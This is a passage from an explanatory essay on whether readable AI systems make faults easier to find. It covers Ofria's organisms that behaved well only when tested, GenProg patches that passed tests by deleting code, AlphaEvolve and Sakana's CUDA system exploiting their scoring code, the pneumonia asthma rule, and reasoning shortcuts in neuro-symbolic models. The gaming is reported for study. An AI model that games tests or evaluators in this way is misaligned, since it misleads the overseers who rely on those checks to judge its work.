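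Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still replicate faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that out-replicated its ancestors there.

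Mutation produced a program that behaved differently on the test inputs, and Ofria's test deleted its competitors, without any organism intending to mislead him. He still faced the problem that people worry about in deceptive AI, a system that behaves well when tested and badly otherwise. The organisms were a few lines of readable instructions with no neural network, but this did not prevent the behaviour, which the selection process caused. Amodei's contrast between trained systems, which may learn to deceive, and ordinary software, which never will, therefore holds only for software that a person wrote.

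Reading the program could have helped Ofria, because an instruction that stops replication in response to a particular input is visible in the code. But he would have had to examine one organism among a large, changing population and suspect that the test inputs mattered.

### GenProg's 55 repairs

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs, at a cost of about $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked all 414 patches behind this result in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output on every test, and correct if it fixed the bug.

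| Stage | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the patches failed at the first stage, even though GenProg is supposed to accept a patch only if it passes the tests. The fault was in how the tests reported their results. When a program finishes, it gives the operating system a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means that nothing went wrong. One of the repaired programs was libtiff, a library for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the exit code was 0 and did not check the image. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output.

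The tests for PHP, a language used to build websites, had a different fault. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could break the script that tested it. When a program finishes normally, the operating system reports its exit code multiplied by 256. When a program crashes, it reports a small number, such as 11. GenProg's code divided the reported number by 256 and dropped the remainder, so a failed test with an exit code of 1 gave 1 and counted as a failure, while a crash gave 0 and counted as a pass. Of the 196 patches for PHP, only 29 were plausible.

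Both faults were in short pieces of readable code. A single line of C did the division, and a programmer who knows how the operating system reports crashes could find the mistake quickly.

### Repair by deletion

The plausible patches genuinely passed every test, but nearly all were still wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing code or by making a function return early.

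Suppose a form should reject ages above 120, but a typo makes it reject ages above 65. The programmer adds a test that requires the form to accept an age of 70. The simplest way to pass the test is to delete the whole age check, but then the form also accepts 700. No test rules this out, because nobody expected a programmer to repair the form that way.

GenProg also removed checks from real software. Libtiff had a faulty check for numbers too large for its memory, and GenProg's patches removed the check. This reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Other patches broke standard features, such as decompressing files.

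To see how much GenProg's evolutionary search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that does little except remove functionality. It can delete code, insert an early return, or force an "if" to take the same branch every time. They compared Kali with GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE.

| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
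|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other systems, although it chose from fewer than 1,700 patches for each bug and they chose from tens of thousands.

GenProg gamed its tests despite being a weak optimiser, which complicates the idea that gaming comes from powerful search. For most of the bugs, the original program already passed every test but one, so a candidate could improve its score by only one point, and nothing rewarded partial progress towards a repair. Qi and colleagues think that evolution can then be little better than random guessing. RSRepair, which guesses at random, reportedly found patches faster. Weak search was enough because the tests were so easy to pass without a real repair. If deleting any of a dozen lines satisfies the tests, a system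 that deletes lines at random will soon succeed.

### What stronger tests changed

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added a test that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When they added two more tests to rule these out and reran it, GenProg produced no patches.

Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, wrote that in their stories, closing the loopholes eventually led to properly repaired programs. The web server fits that description, but GenProg could not have properly repaired most of these 105 bugs, because it can only rearrange code that is already in the program. A later system called SPR could in principle write a correct patch for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches. Of the 105 bugs, 36 turned out to be places where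 the developers had deliberately changed what the program did.

The better tests made GenProg safer to use. A programmer may install a plausible patch and lose a security check, but if GenProg produces no patch, the programmer knows that the bug is still there. But the earlier tests had also made GenProg look far more capable than it was, and improving the tests could not make it more capable.

Knowledge of how people repair programs did help. Another system, Prophet, learned from a large collection of human patches which kinds of change tend to be right, and tried those first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. The patterns it learned work like the prior in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse.

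### People who read the patches

GenProg's patches are ordinary program text, and its developers put them online. Researchers published several papers about them over the next three years, and others cited the 55 repairs as an established result. Qi and colleagues found no systematic check of whether the patches were correct. AE's developers had written software to detect when two patches do the same thing, but their paper does not mention that most of the patches simply delete code.

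In one of those papers, *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) showed programmers some of the patches and asked them questions that come up when maintaining someone else's code. They concluded that people could maintain GenProg's patches "with equal accuracy and less effort" than human-written patches. Qi and colleagues found this less surprising once they knew that most of the patches were deletions, which leave less code to understand. They also noted that the study gives no indication that any of the programmers thought the patches were wrong.

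The study shows that people can read a faulty program closely, understand it well enough to answer questions about it, and give no sign that they noticed the fault. It does not prove that the programmers would have missed the errors if asked about them. Later experiments on readers of predictive models came closer to testing that. The programmers were answering questions about maintenance, and someone working out what a variable contains on line 12 has no reason to mention that line 9 should not have been deleted.

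The work of Qi and colleagues is the best evidence that transparency helped people detect wrong patches. They read each plausible patch in its context, compared it with the developers' own repair, and wrote a test to expose each wrong patch they examined. The patches were clear enough that they had no trouble deciding which were right. They could do this only because GenProg's developers had published everything, including the test scripts. They repeatedly asked for the patches from another system, PAR, but never received them.

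Even when they were wrong, Kali's deletions often pointed to the line or function that the human developers later changed, so a programmer can use them as clues to find the bug sooner.

### How GenProg's developers responded

GenProg's developers did not dispute the importance of tests. Weimer described the fault in the PHP tests in a 2013 talk, two years before Qi and colleagues counted its effects. The talk included a formula in which the quality of a repair is the lower of the technique's quality and the tests' quality. As Qi and colleagues understood it, the maintainers of GenProg's bug collection were correcting the faulty scripts by 2015. Weimer had also commented on a draft of their paper. But the final run produced no patches, which suggests that the technique had been a limit too.

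Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's main developers, also co-authored *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), which examined overfitting in automatic repair. A patch overfits when it passes the tests used to create it but fails others. In *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search*, Ke, Stolee and colleagues, including Le Goues, cite that paper and ask how a patch performs on tests that the repair system never saw.

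Suppose a faulty program should return the median of three numbers, and the repair system has two tests, with inputs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1). A patch that always returns the second number passes both. If the researchers have held back a third test, (2, 9, 5), they can tell that the repair is wrong without reading it, because the patched program returns 9 instead of 5.

This kind of overfitting is both specification gaming, because the patch passes the two stated tests, and misgeneralisation, because it fails on a new case. A few tests rank many pairs of programs differently from how their users would, as one would expect from Skalse and colleagues' theorem on proxies.

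The withheld test gives the evidence that reading the code is supposed to give, with much less effort, and it would work equally well on a neural network. However, people who did not think to test an age of 700 in the first set of tests may also miss it in the second, while a reader who sees that the check is gone will realise that the program accepts any age.

### Language models that write the code

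In several recent systems, language models perform mutation and crossover. They write code with sensible names and comments, so the programs are usually easier to read than the ones Feldt evolved, although the models themselves are not human-readable.

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Terence Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and Tao reported that it was very good at finding exploits in their scoring code. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Their first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that unequal distances counted as equal. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, which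 requires the distances to be truly equal.

Also in 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to speed up code for Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the originals. Within days, outside programmers found that one of the headline results was slower. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs skip the check that their answers were right. The programs were public and readable, as GenProg's patches had been, but people checked them sooner because a hundredfold speed-up was hard to believe.

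The closest modern counterpart to GenProg's experiment is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which language models repair real faults in popular Python projects. Wang, Pradel and Liu reported in 2025 that 7.8% of the patches SWE-bench had counted as correct failed tests that the projects' developers had written but the benchmark had not run. GenProg's failure rate was far higher, with 105 of its 110 plausible patches wrong, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Qi and colleagues also judged patches by reading them. Language models probably have an advantage similar to Prophet's, because they have learned from a great deal of human code and so tend to propose the kind of change a person would make.

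### Counting the catalogue

The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna compiled a catalogue of systems that gamed their objectives, drawing on submissions and earlier lists. A copy of the catalogue, confusingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, labels each of its 69 entries with a type of system. The table below groups these labels to show which types appear most often, putting evolutionary algorithms, genetic algorithms, evolved creatures and evolved organisms together.

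| Type of system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary or genetic | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 |
| Language model | 7 |
| Reward modelling (the system learns its reward from human judgements) | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 7 |

Evolutionary systems have the most entries, but the labels record how a system searches, not whether people can read the result, so the count doesn't show that readable systems game more than opaque ones. Many of the evolved creatures and game players were controlled by neural networks. Only about six of the 26 evolutionary entries clearly involve program text or readable rules: two about Eurisko, two about GenProg, Feldt's aircraft brakes and Ofria's organisms. The labels are also rough. Eurisko is counted as a genetic algorithm, and moving its two entries to "other" would leave evolution and reinforcement learning tied at 24.

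The sources are also uneven. An older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, records where each entry came from, and 13 of the 26 evolutionary entries come from a collection that Lehman et al. compiled by asking colleagues for stories. Without it, reinforcement learning would probably have the most entries by a wide margin. The labelled copy has nothing newer than 2023, so it misses AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer.

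Most importantly, the catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates. It lists GenProg twice, for the empty list and the deleted file. Qi and colleagues found that 409 of the 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported as repairs were wrong, and the catalogue includes none of them.

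## The pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained both readable and opaque models on the same records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. This was close to a matched comparison of the two kinds of system.

Many people with pneumonia can recover at home, which is more comfortable and far cheaper than a hospital stay. The team wanted to help doctors identify these patients without sending home anyone who needed hospital care.

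### Eight models trained on the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of the patients died. Medical experts picked 46 facts about each patient that might matter, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

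One of the readable models was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative weight lowers it, so anyone can see the direction of each effect. Another was a rule learner, which searched the records for if-then rules, such as one that predicted survival for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. Its rule sets contained 204 rules on average, each easy to read.

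The neural network had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues warned that it was hard to inspect what such a network had learned, or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

The team compared the models by using each one to select the patients most likely to survive, then counting how many of those patients died. When it selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, whichever model it used. When it selected anywhere from 10% to 60%, the death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, so the opaque network had no clear advantage by this measure. The team calculated that it would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases over two million, to show reliably that another model differed from logistic regression.

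The rule learner could go wrong if it maximised a bad proxy. The usual objective in machine learning was the share of correct predictions, which treats every mistake as equally bad. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of using this objective. The program labelled 98.9% of the test patients low risk and was right 89.9% of the time, but it had labelled 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk.

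They then made each overlooked death count 30 times as much as a false alarm. The program now labelled 35% of the patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. This fixed one fault in the objective, but another remained because the records showed who had died in hospital, while the team wanted to know who would be safe at home.

### Why asthma looked protective

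*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner produced the rule "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)", meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a member of the team, recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that he asked the project's doctors about the rule at the next meeting.

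The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they seek help sooner. Hospitals then admit them immediately, often to intensive care, and this treatment works so well that fewer of them die.

Some invented figures show why acting on the rule would be dangerous.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died after the care they received | 6% | 11% |
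| Would have died at home | 25% | 15% |

The records cover only asthma patients who were treated in hospital, whose risk was lower than other patients'. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk for asthma patients who go without that treatment, which is higher than other patients' risk. More records from the same hospitals would not help, because none of them describes an asthma patient who stayed at home.

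Testing the model on held-out patients would not expose the fault either, because those patients had received the same kind of care as the ones in the training data. A model that ranked asthma patients as low risk would therefore score better on the test than one that ranked them correctly for the team's purpose.

This is misgeneralisation, because a pattern that held for patients treated in hospital would have been used to decide whom to admit. Using the model would have caused the distribution shift by changing the treatment that made its predictions true. Caruana notes that the same prediction would suit an insurer that only wanted to know how many patients would survive under current care.

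The team knew, without reading any model, that it was assuming patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Both of its 1990s papers stated this assumption, and Ambrosino and colleagues listed it as a limitation because their data contained no outpatients. The asthma rule identified a particular group of patients for whom the assumption was false. Neither 1990s paper includes the rule, so the account of its discovery comes from Caruana, but the 2015 study found the same pattern in the same 14,199 records.

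### Why the team gave up the neural network

The rule learner and the logistic regression both learned the pattern, even though they were readable. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the neural network had "certainly" learned it too, because it was more accurate and had trained on the same data. That inference is reasonable, but nobody reported checking it, which leaves a gap in an otherwise close comparison.

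Even without understanding the network, the team could have tested whether it linked asthma to lower risk. They could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each test patient's record, left everything else the same and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients.

The team rejected the network because it might have had other problems that nobody had thought of yet. Caruana and colleagues gave the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the hospital might have sent these women home. The team decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. In a logistic regression model, someone could fix the asthma problem by changing one negative weight to zero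 or a positive number.

This is a strong practical case for the diagnostic claim, but it depends partly on how people study the opaque model. The team could have repeated the switching test for all 46 facts and given the doctors a list of the average effects. The list would probably have shown the asthma effect, along with anything else that looked wrong. It could still have missed effects that appear only when facts are combined, such as a blood test that matters only in older patients.

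The team may not have given up much accuracy by choosing a readable model, although one comparison suggests it did. Accuracy is often measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues reported that on one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, the readable model, only 0.77.

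These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which compared 11 models on a later group of 2,287 patients. These models predicted deaths, severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 and the readable rule learner 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers chose its variables. The network's large lead over logistic regression is therefore more evidence of a problem with that one regression than of a weakness in readable models generally.

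The 2005 paper also estimated that the network could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom 132 had gone to hospital. The estimate assumed that those 132 would have done equally well at home, but the asthma rule had already given reason to doubt that assumption. Counting some intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes may have reduced the danger of underestimating risk, because patients saved by intensive care no longer always looked like low-risk cases.

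### Curves in place of weights

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was as accurate as the opaque ones. It was a generalised additive model, which adds up contributions from separate facts about a patient, as logistic regression does, but can use a curve for each fact instead of a single weight. A single weight for age adds the same amount to the score for each extra year, whether the patient is 30 or 80, while a curve can stay flat until 50 and then climb.

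Their version, called GA2M, also includes terms for pairs of facts:

risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁ and x₂ are facts about the patient, such as age and breathing rate, and f₁ and f₂ are their curves. The term f₁₂ depends on both facts together, and a person can view it as a coloured map. The program first fits the separate curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and adds the best ones. For pneumonia it added 10 pairs to the 46 single terms.

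The risk score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and this formula converts it to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. The model adds 0.35 for a patient aged 86, which raises the risk to 14% if nothing else contributes. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

The table gives each model's AUC on two tasks, predicting pneumonia deaths and predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to read because each combines many decision trees.

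| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison leaves out the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. That margin would put the network at roughly 0.86, level with GA2M.

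### Finding and editing the asthma term

GA2M learned that asthma lowers risk, just as the older models had. A patient either has asthma or doesn't, so the graph for asthma had only two values. Anyone who looked at it could see the problem, because the value for having asthma was below zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the term subtracts 0.3. A patient with an otherwise average score then has a predicted risk of 7.6% instead of 10%. An editor can set the term to zero, which restores the 10%, or change it to plus 0.3, which gives 13%. The other 55 terms stay unchanged, so the editor doesn't need to retrain the model.

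However, the editor cannot work out the right number from the records, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home, so a doctor has to estimate it from experience. The model makes this estimate easy to enter but does not help the doctor make it accurate.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that other facts, such as wheezing, partly indicate who has asthma. If asthma stays in the data, its term can absorb much of the misleading pattern, and an editor can then cancel that term, though some of the pattern may remain in related terms.

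GA2M also revealed similar patterns that the team had missed in the 1990s. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got faster and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading all its rules would not have revealed those two patterns.

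The heart-rate curve also looked strange, because the data contained no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. This led Caruana and colleagues to work out that every normal rate had been coded as zero in the hospital records. They called this surprising, although the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, had already explained the coding in a note under its list of variables.

The predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86, and as with MYCIN's rules, people could read what the model did without learning why. The first jump might come from retirement. The second might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

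The 30-day model was much harder to inspect. It drew on 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor could use such a list to understand a prediction, but a mistake like the asthma term might never appear on it. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* would lead us to expect this difficulty in a readable model that covers more of the world.

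### Who can recognise a wrong rule

Caruana wrote that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. Most people know that asthma affects breathing and would expect it to make pneumonia worse. But the team needed doctors to explain why the records showed the opposite, and to judge that the pattern was probably real and not a mistake in the data. Without that explanation, the team might have kept the rule because the data supported it.

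Fewer people could judge a curve for albumin or creatinine, two substances measured in blood tests. The Leeds program's table might have looked reasonable even to a doctor.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to say how a prediction would change if one input changed. People's answers became less accurate as the models required more operations. Someone who can't reliably follow a model's calculation will struggle to foresee where the model will go wrong.

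### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see inside a model are better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

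In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups each saw a different version of a model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment and either showed its weights or was a black box. The fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

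For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. The model was a weighted sum, like Dantzig's diet program, so a third bathroom added as much to the predicted price as the first.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more likely than others to follow the model when it was right. People who saw the weights were worse than people who saw a black box at correcting the model's two large mistakes. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, produced similar results.

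The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Participants who didn't get the note were again worse at correcting the mistakes if they could see the weights, but the note almost eliminated this difference.

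This is evidence against a simple version of the diagnostic claim, that showing people how a model works is enough to help them catch its errors. But it does not contradict the asthma case, because the tasks were different. The pneumonia team examined the model itself before using it, and the mistake was visible in a single rule. Participants in the apartment study priced one apartment after another. The weights could all look reasonable, since bathrooms do usually add to a price, so to find the mistake a participant had to notice the unusual apartment and realise that the usual weight no longer applied.

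The participants were also members of the public, while the pneumonia team included doctors who could discuss a strange rule at a meeting. In the first experiment, participants received a flat $2.50. Like the programmers who read GenProg's wrong patches, they were not looking for faults in the program.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied after-the-fact explanations of neural networks. They trained networks to rely on irrelevant clues. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network learned to estimate age from the tag. They then added the tag to other X-rays, and counted the network as relying on it if this changed the network's answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the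 time. The same kind of test could have shown whether the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern.

Two hundred people then judged whether networks that identified dog breeds were reliable enough to use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the networks might rely on irrelevant clues and did not warn the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in a control condition, only the predictions. The first kind highlighted the pixels that seemed to matter most, the second measured the influence of concepts that a person had named, and the third listed the most influential training images.

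None of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned. Among those who had, the researchers found evidence that only the concept method worked, and only for clues that were easy to see. In separate measurements without participants, the methods performed especially poorly with a blurred background. Highlighted pixels also sometimes made a sound network appear to rely on an irrelevant clue.

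*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a score that can compare all kinds of explanation. The disagreement may come partly from what each study measured. An explanation can contain enough information to distinguish faulty models from sound ones even if a person looking at it doesn't recognise the fault.

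The blue teams in the exercise Amodei described did better, but unlike the unwarned participants and the pneumonia team, they knew there was a flaw to find.

The pneumonia team noticed the problem without being warned about it because the rule was written in ordinary words and contradicted something most people believe. If the same pattern had involved sodium levels, a computer scientist reading the rule would probably have had no reason to mention it to the doctors.

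## Neural systems built around readable concepts

People could read the asthma rule because the hospital records already described each patient in named facts. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and no single pixel means "pedestrian". Researchers have therefore built hybrid systems, in which a neural network turns the raw input into named concepts and a further stage derives the answer from them.

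A concept bottleneck model has two stages. In a model that identifies birds, the first stage scores a photograph for concepts such as "red head" or "long beak", and the second predicts the species from those scores alone. Developers usually train the first stage on pictures that people have labelled with the concepts. If the model gets a bird wrong, a person can look for the wrong score, correct it and see whether the answer changes.

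A neuro-symbolic system passes its concepts to fixed logical rules. A self-driving car might have the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", which people wrote and can read. But developers often label only the right decision for each picture and leave the network to learn what counts as a pedestrian. In both designs the network that produces the concepts stays opaque, so a reader has to trust that each concept means what its name suggests.

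### Right sums from wrong digits

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied reasoning shortcuts, which can make that trust misplaced. In a reasoning shortcut, the logic is right and the answers fit the training data as well as possible, but the concepts are wrong.

A small example, based on one of their tests, shows how this happens. A system sees pairs of handwritten digits and has a rule for adding them. Its developers give it only four sums, 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12 and 2 + 8 = 10, and don't label the individual digits. If the system reads 0 as some number t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to get the first sum right. The second sum then requires it to read 4 as 4 + t, the third 8 as 8 − t, and the fourth 2 as 2 + t. Any t from 0 to 5 satisfies all four sums, but if t were 6, the system would have to read 4 as 10, which isn't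 a digit.

| t | Reads 0 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 6 as | Reads 8 as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

All six readings give the correct answer to all four sums, so thousands more pictures of the same four pairs would not rule any of them out. With the last reading, the system would justify its first answer as "5 + 1 = 6".

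Even a new pair may not expose the mistake. Every reading gives the correct sum for 0 and 8, because the two errors cancel. For 0 and 2 the errors add together, and the last reading gives 12 instead of 2. This is misgeneralisation, and it also resembles specification gaming, since correct sums were a proxy for correct digits. However, the intended reading scores just as well as the wrong ones.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous hypothetical case. A car trained with the stopping rule could mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop whenever it should. Its developers might then reuse the same concepts in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a person in the road for a red light, detect no pedestrian,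 and drive on towards them.

Naming the concepts makes this fault easier to find, because anyone who compared them with the pictures would quickly catch either mistake. But people may not think to check. In an ordinary logic program, the programmer decides what "pedestrian" refers to, and the 2025 overview warns that people are likely to assume the same of a learned concept.

### How often shortcuts appear, and what removes them

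In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems on two simple tasks, adding two digits and judging parity (whether three binary digits contain an odd number of ones). The training data included every possible combination of digits. They trained models until 30 of each kind gave nearly perfect answers, then counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
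|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

These models could interpret the whole input at once, so a model given a 3 and a 5 could label them 4 and 4, which have the same sum. When the researchers made the models interpret each digit separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks. One way to do this is to use the same network for every digit. Two pictures of a 3 must then add up to 6, which is only possible if the network labels each one 3.

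This remedy fails when the training data leave out too many pairs, as in the four-sum example. In another test, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Without further help, the three systems scored 85, 99 and 98 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. The next table gives the digit scores after various remedies.

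| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels, plus a push to use all digits equally often | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both of these, plus reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the system to redraw each picture from its reading, so it can't give two different digits the same value. In the four-sum example, this rules out the readings with t from 1 to 4, since each gives two digits the same value. But it leaves the last reading, in which all five digits are wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and of labelling concepts.

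Adding a second task worked very well. If the developers also say that 0 × 6 = 0, only the correct reading remains possible. In an experiment with a few digit pairs, all three systems scored about 0 on the digits when they learned only sums, and at least 98 when they learned sums and products together. However, many real applications lack a convenient second task.

The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, using 21 concepts and a set of safety rules that its decisions had to obey. It scored 71.4 on driving decisions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the decision score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by decision score would therefore have chosen the one with the lower concept score.

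Later research has looked for less demanding remedies. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the network compares new inputs with prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. The method needs very few labels, and the paper reports strong results on a benchmark designed to provoke shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that the way a system connects its logic to its network matters a great deal.

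A better connection may steer training towards the right reading, but four sums still can't rule out the other five readings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries, which are ways to relabel the concepts while still satisfying every constraint. Marconato and colleagues say in their overview, revised in August 2026, that a new architecture alone cannot prevent shortcuts and that finding effective remedies without expensive labelling is still an open problem.

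### Scores that carry more than their names

Labelling the concepts guards against reasoning shortcuts, but even when people label every concept, a concept bottleneck model's scores can carry information that the labels don't. Suppose a model has only one concept, "red head", and must distinguish two equally common species that both have red heads. The correct label is "yes" for both, so a classifier using only that label could not exceed 50% accuracy. But the model's first stage produces a score between 0 and 1. If it gives one species 0.91 and the other 0.97, the second stage can tell them apart every time, while a person reading the model sees "red head: yes" for both.

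This is concept leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues examined in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow, which is 50 percentage points here. The paper also warns that human corrections can make a leaky model less accurate. If someone corrects both scores to 1, the model's accuracy falls to chance.

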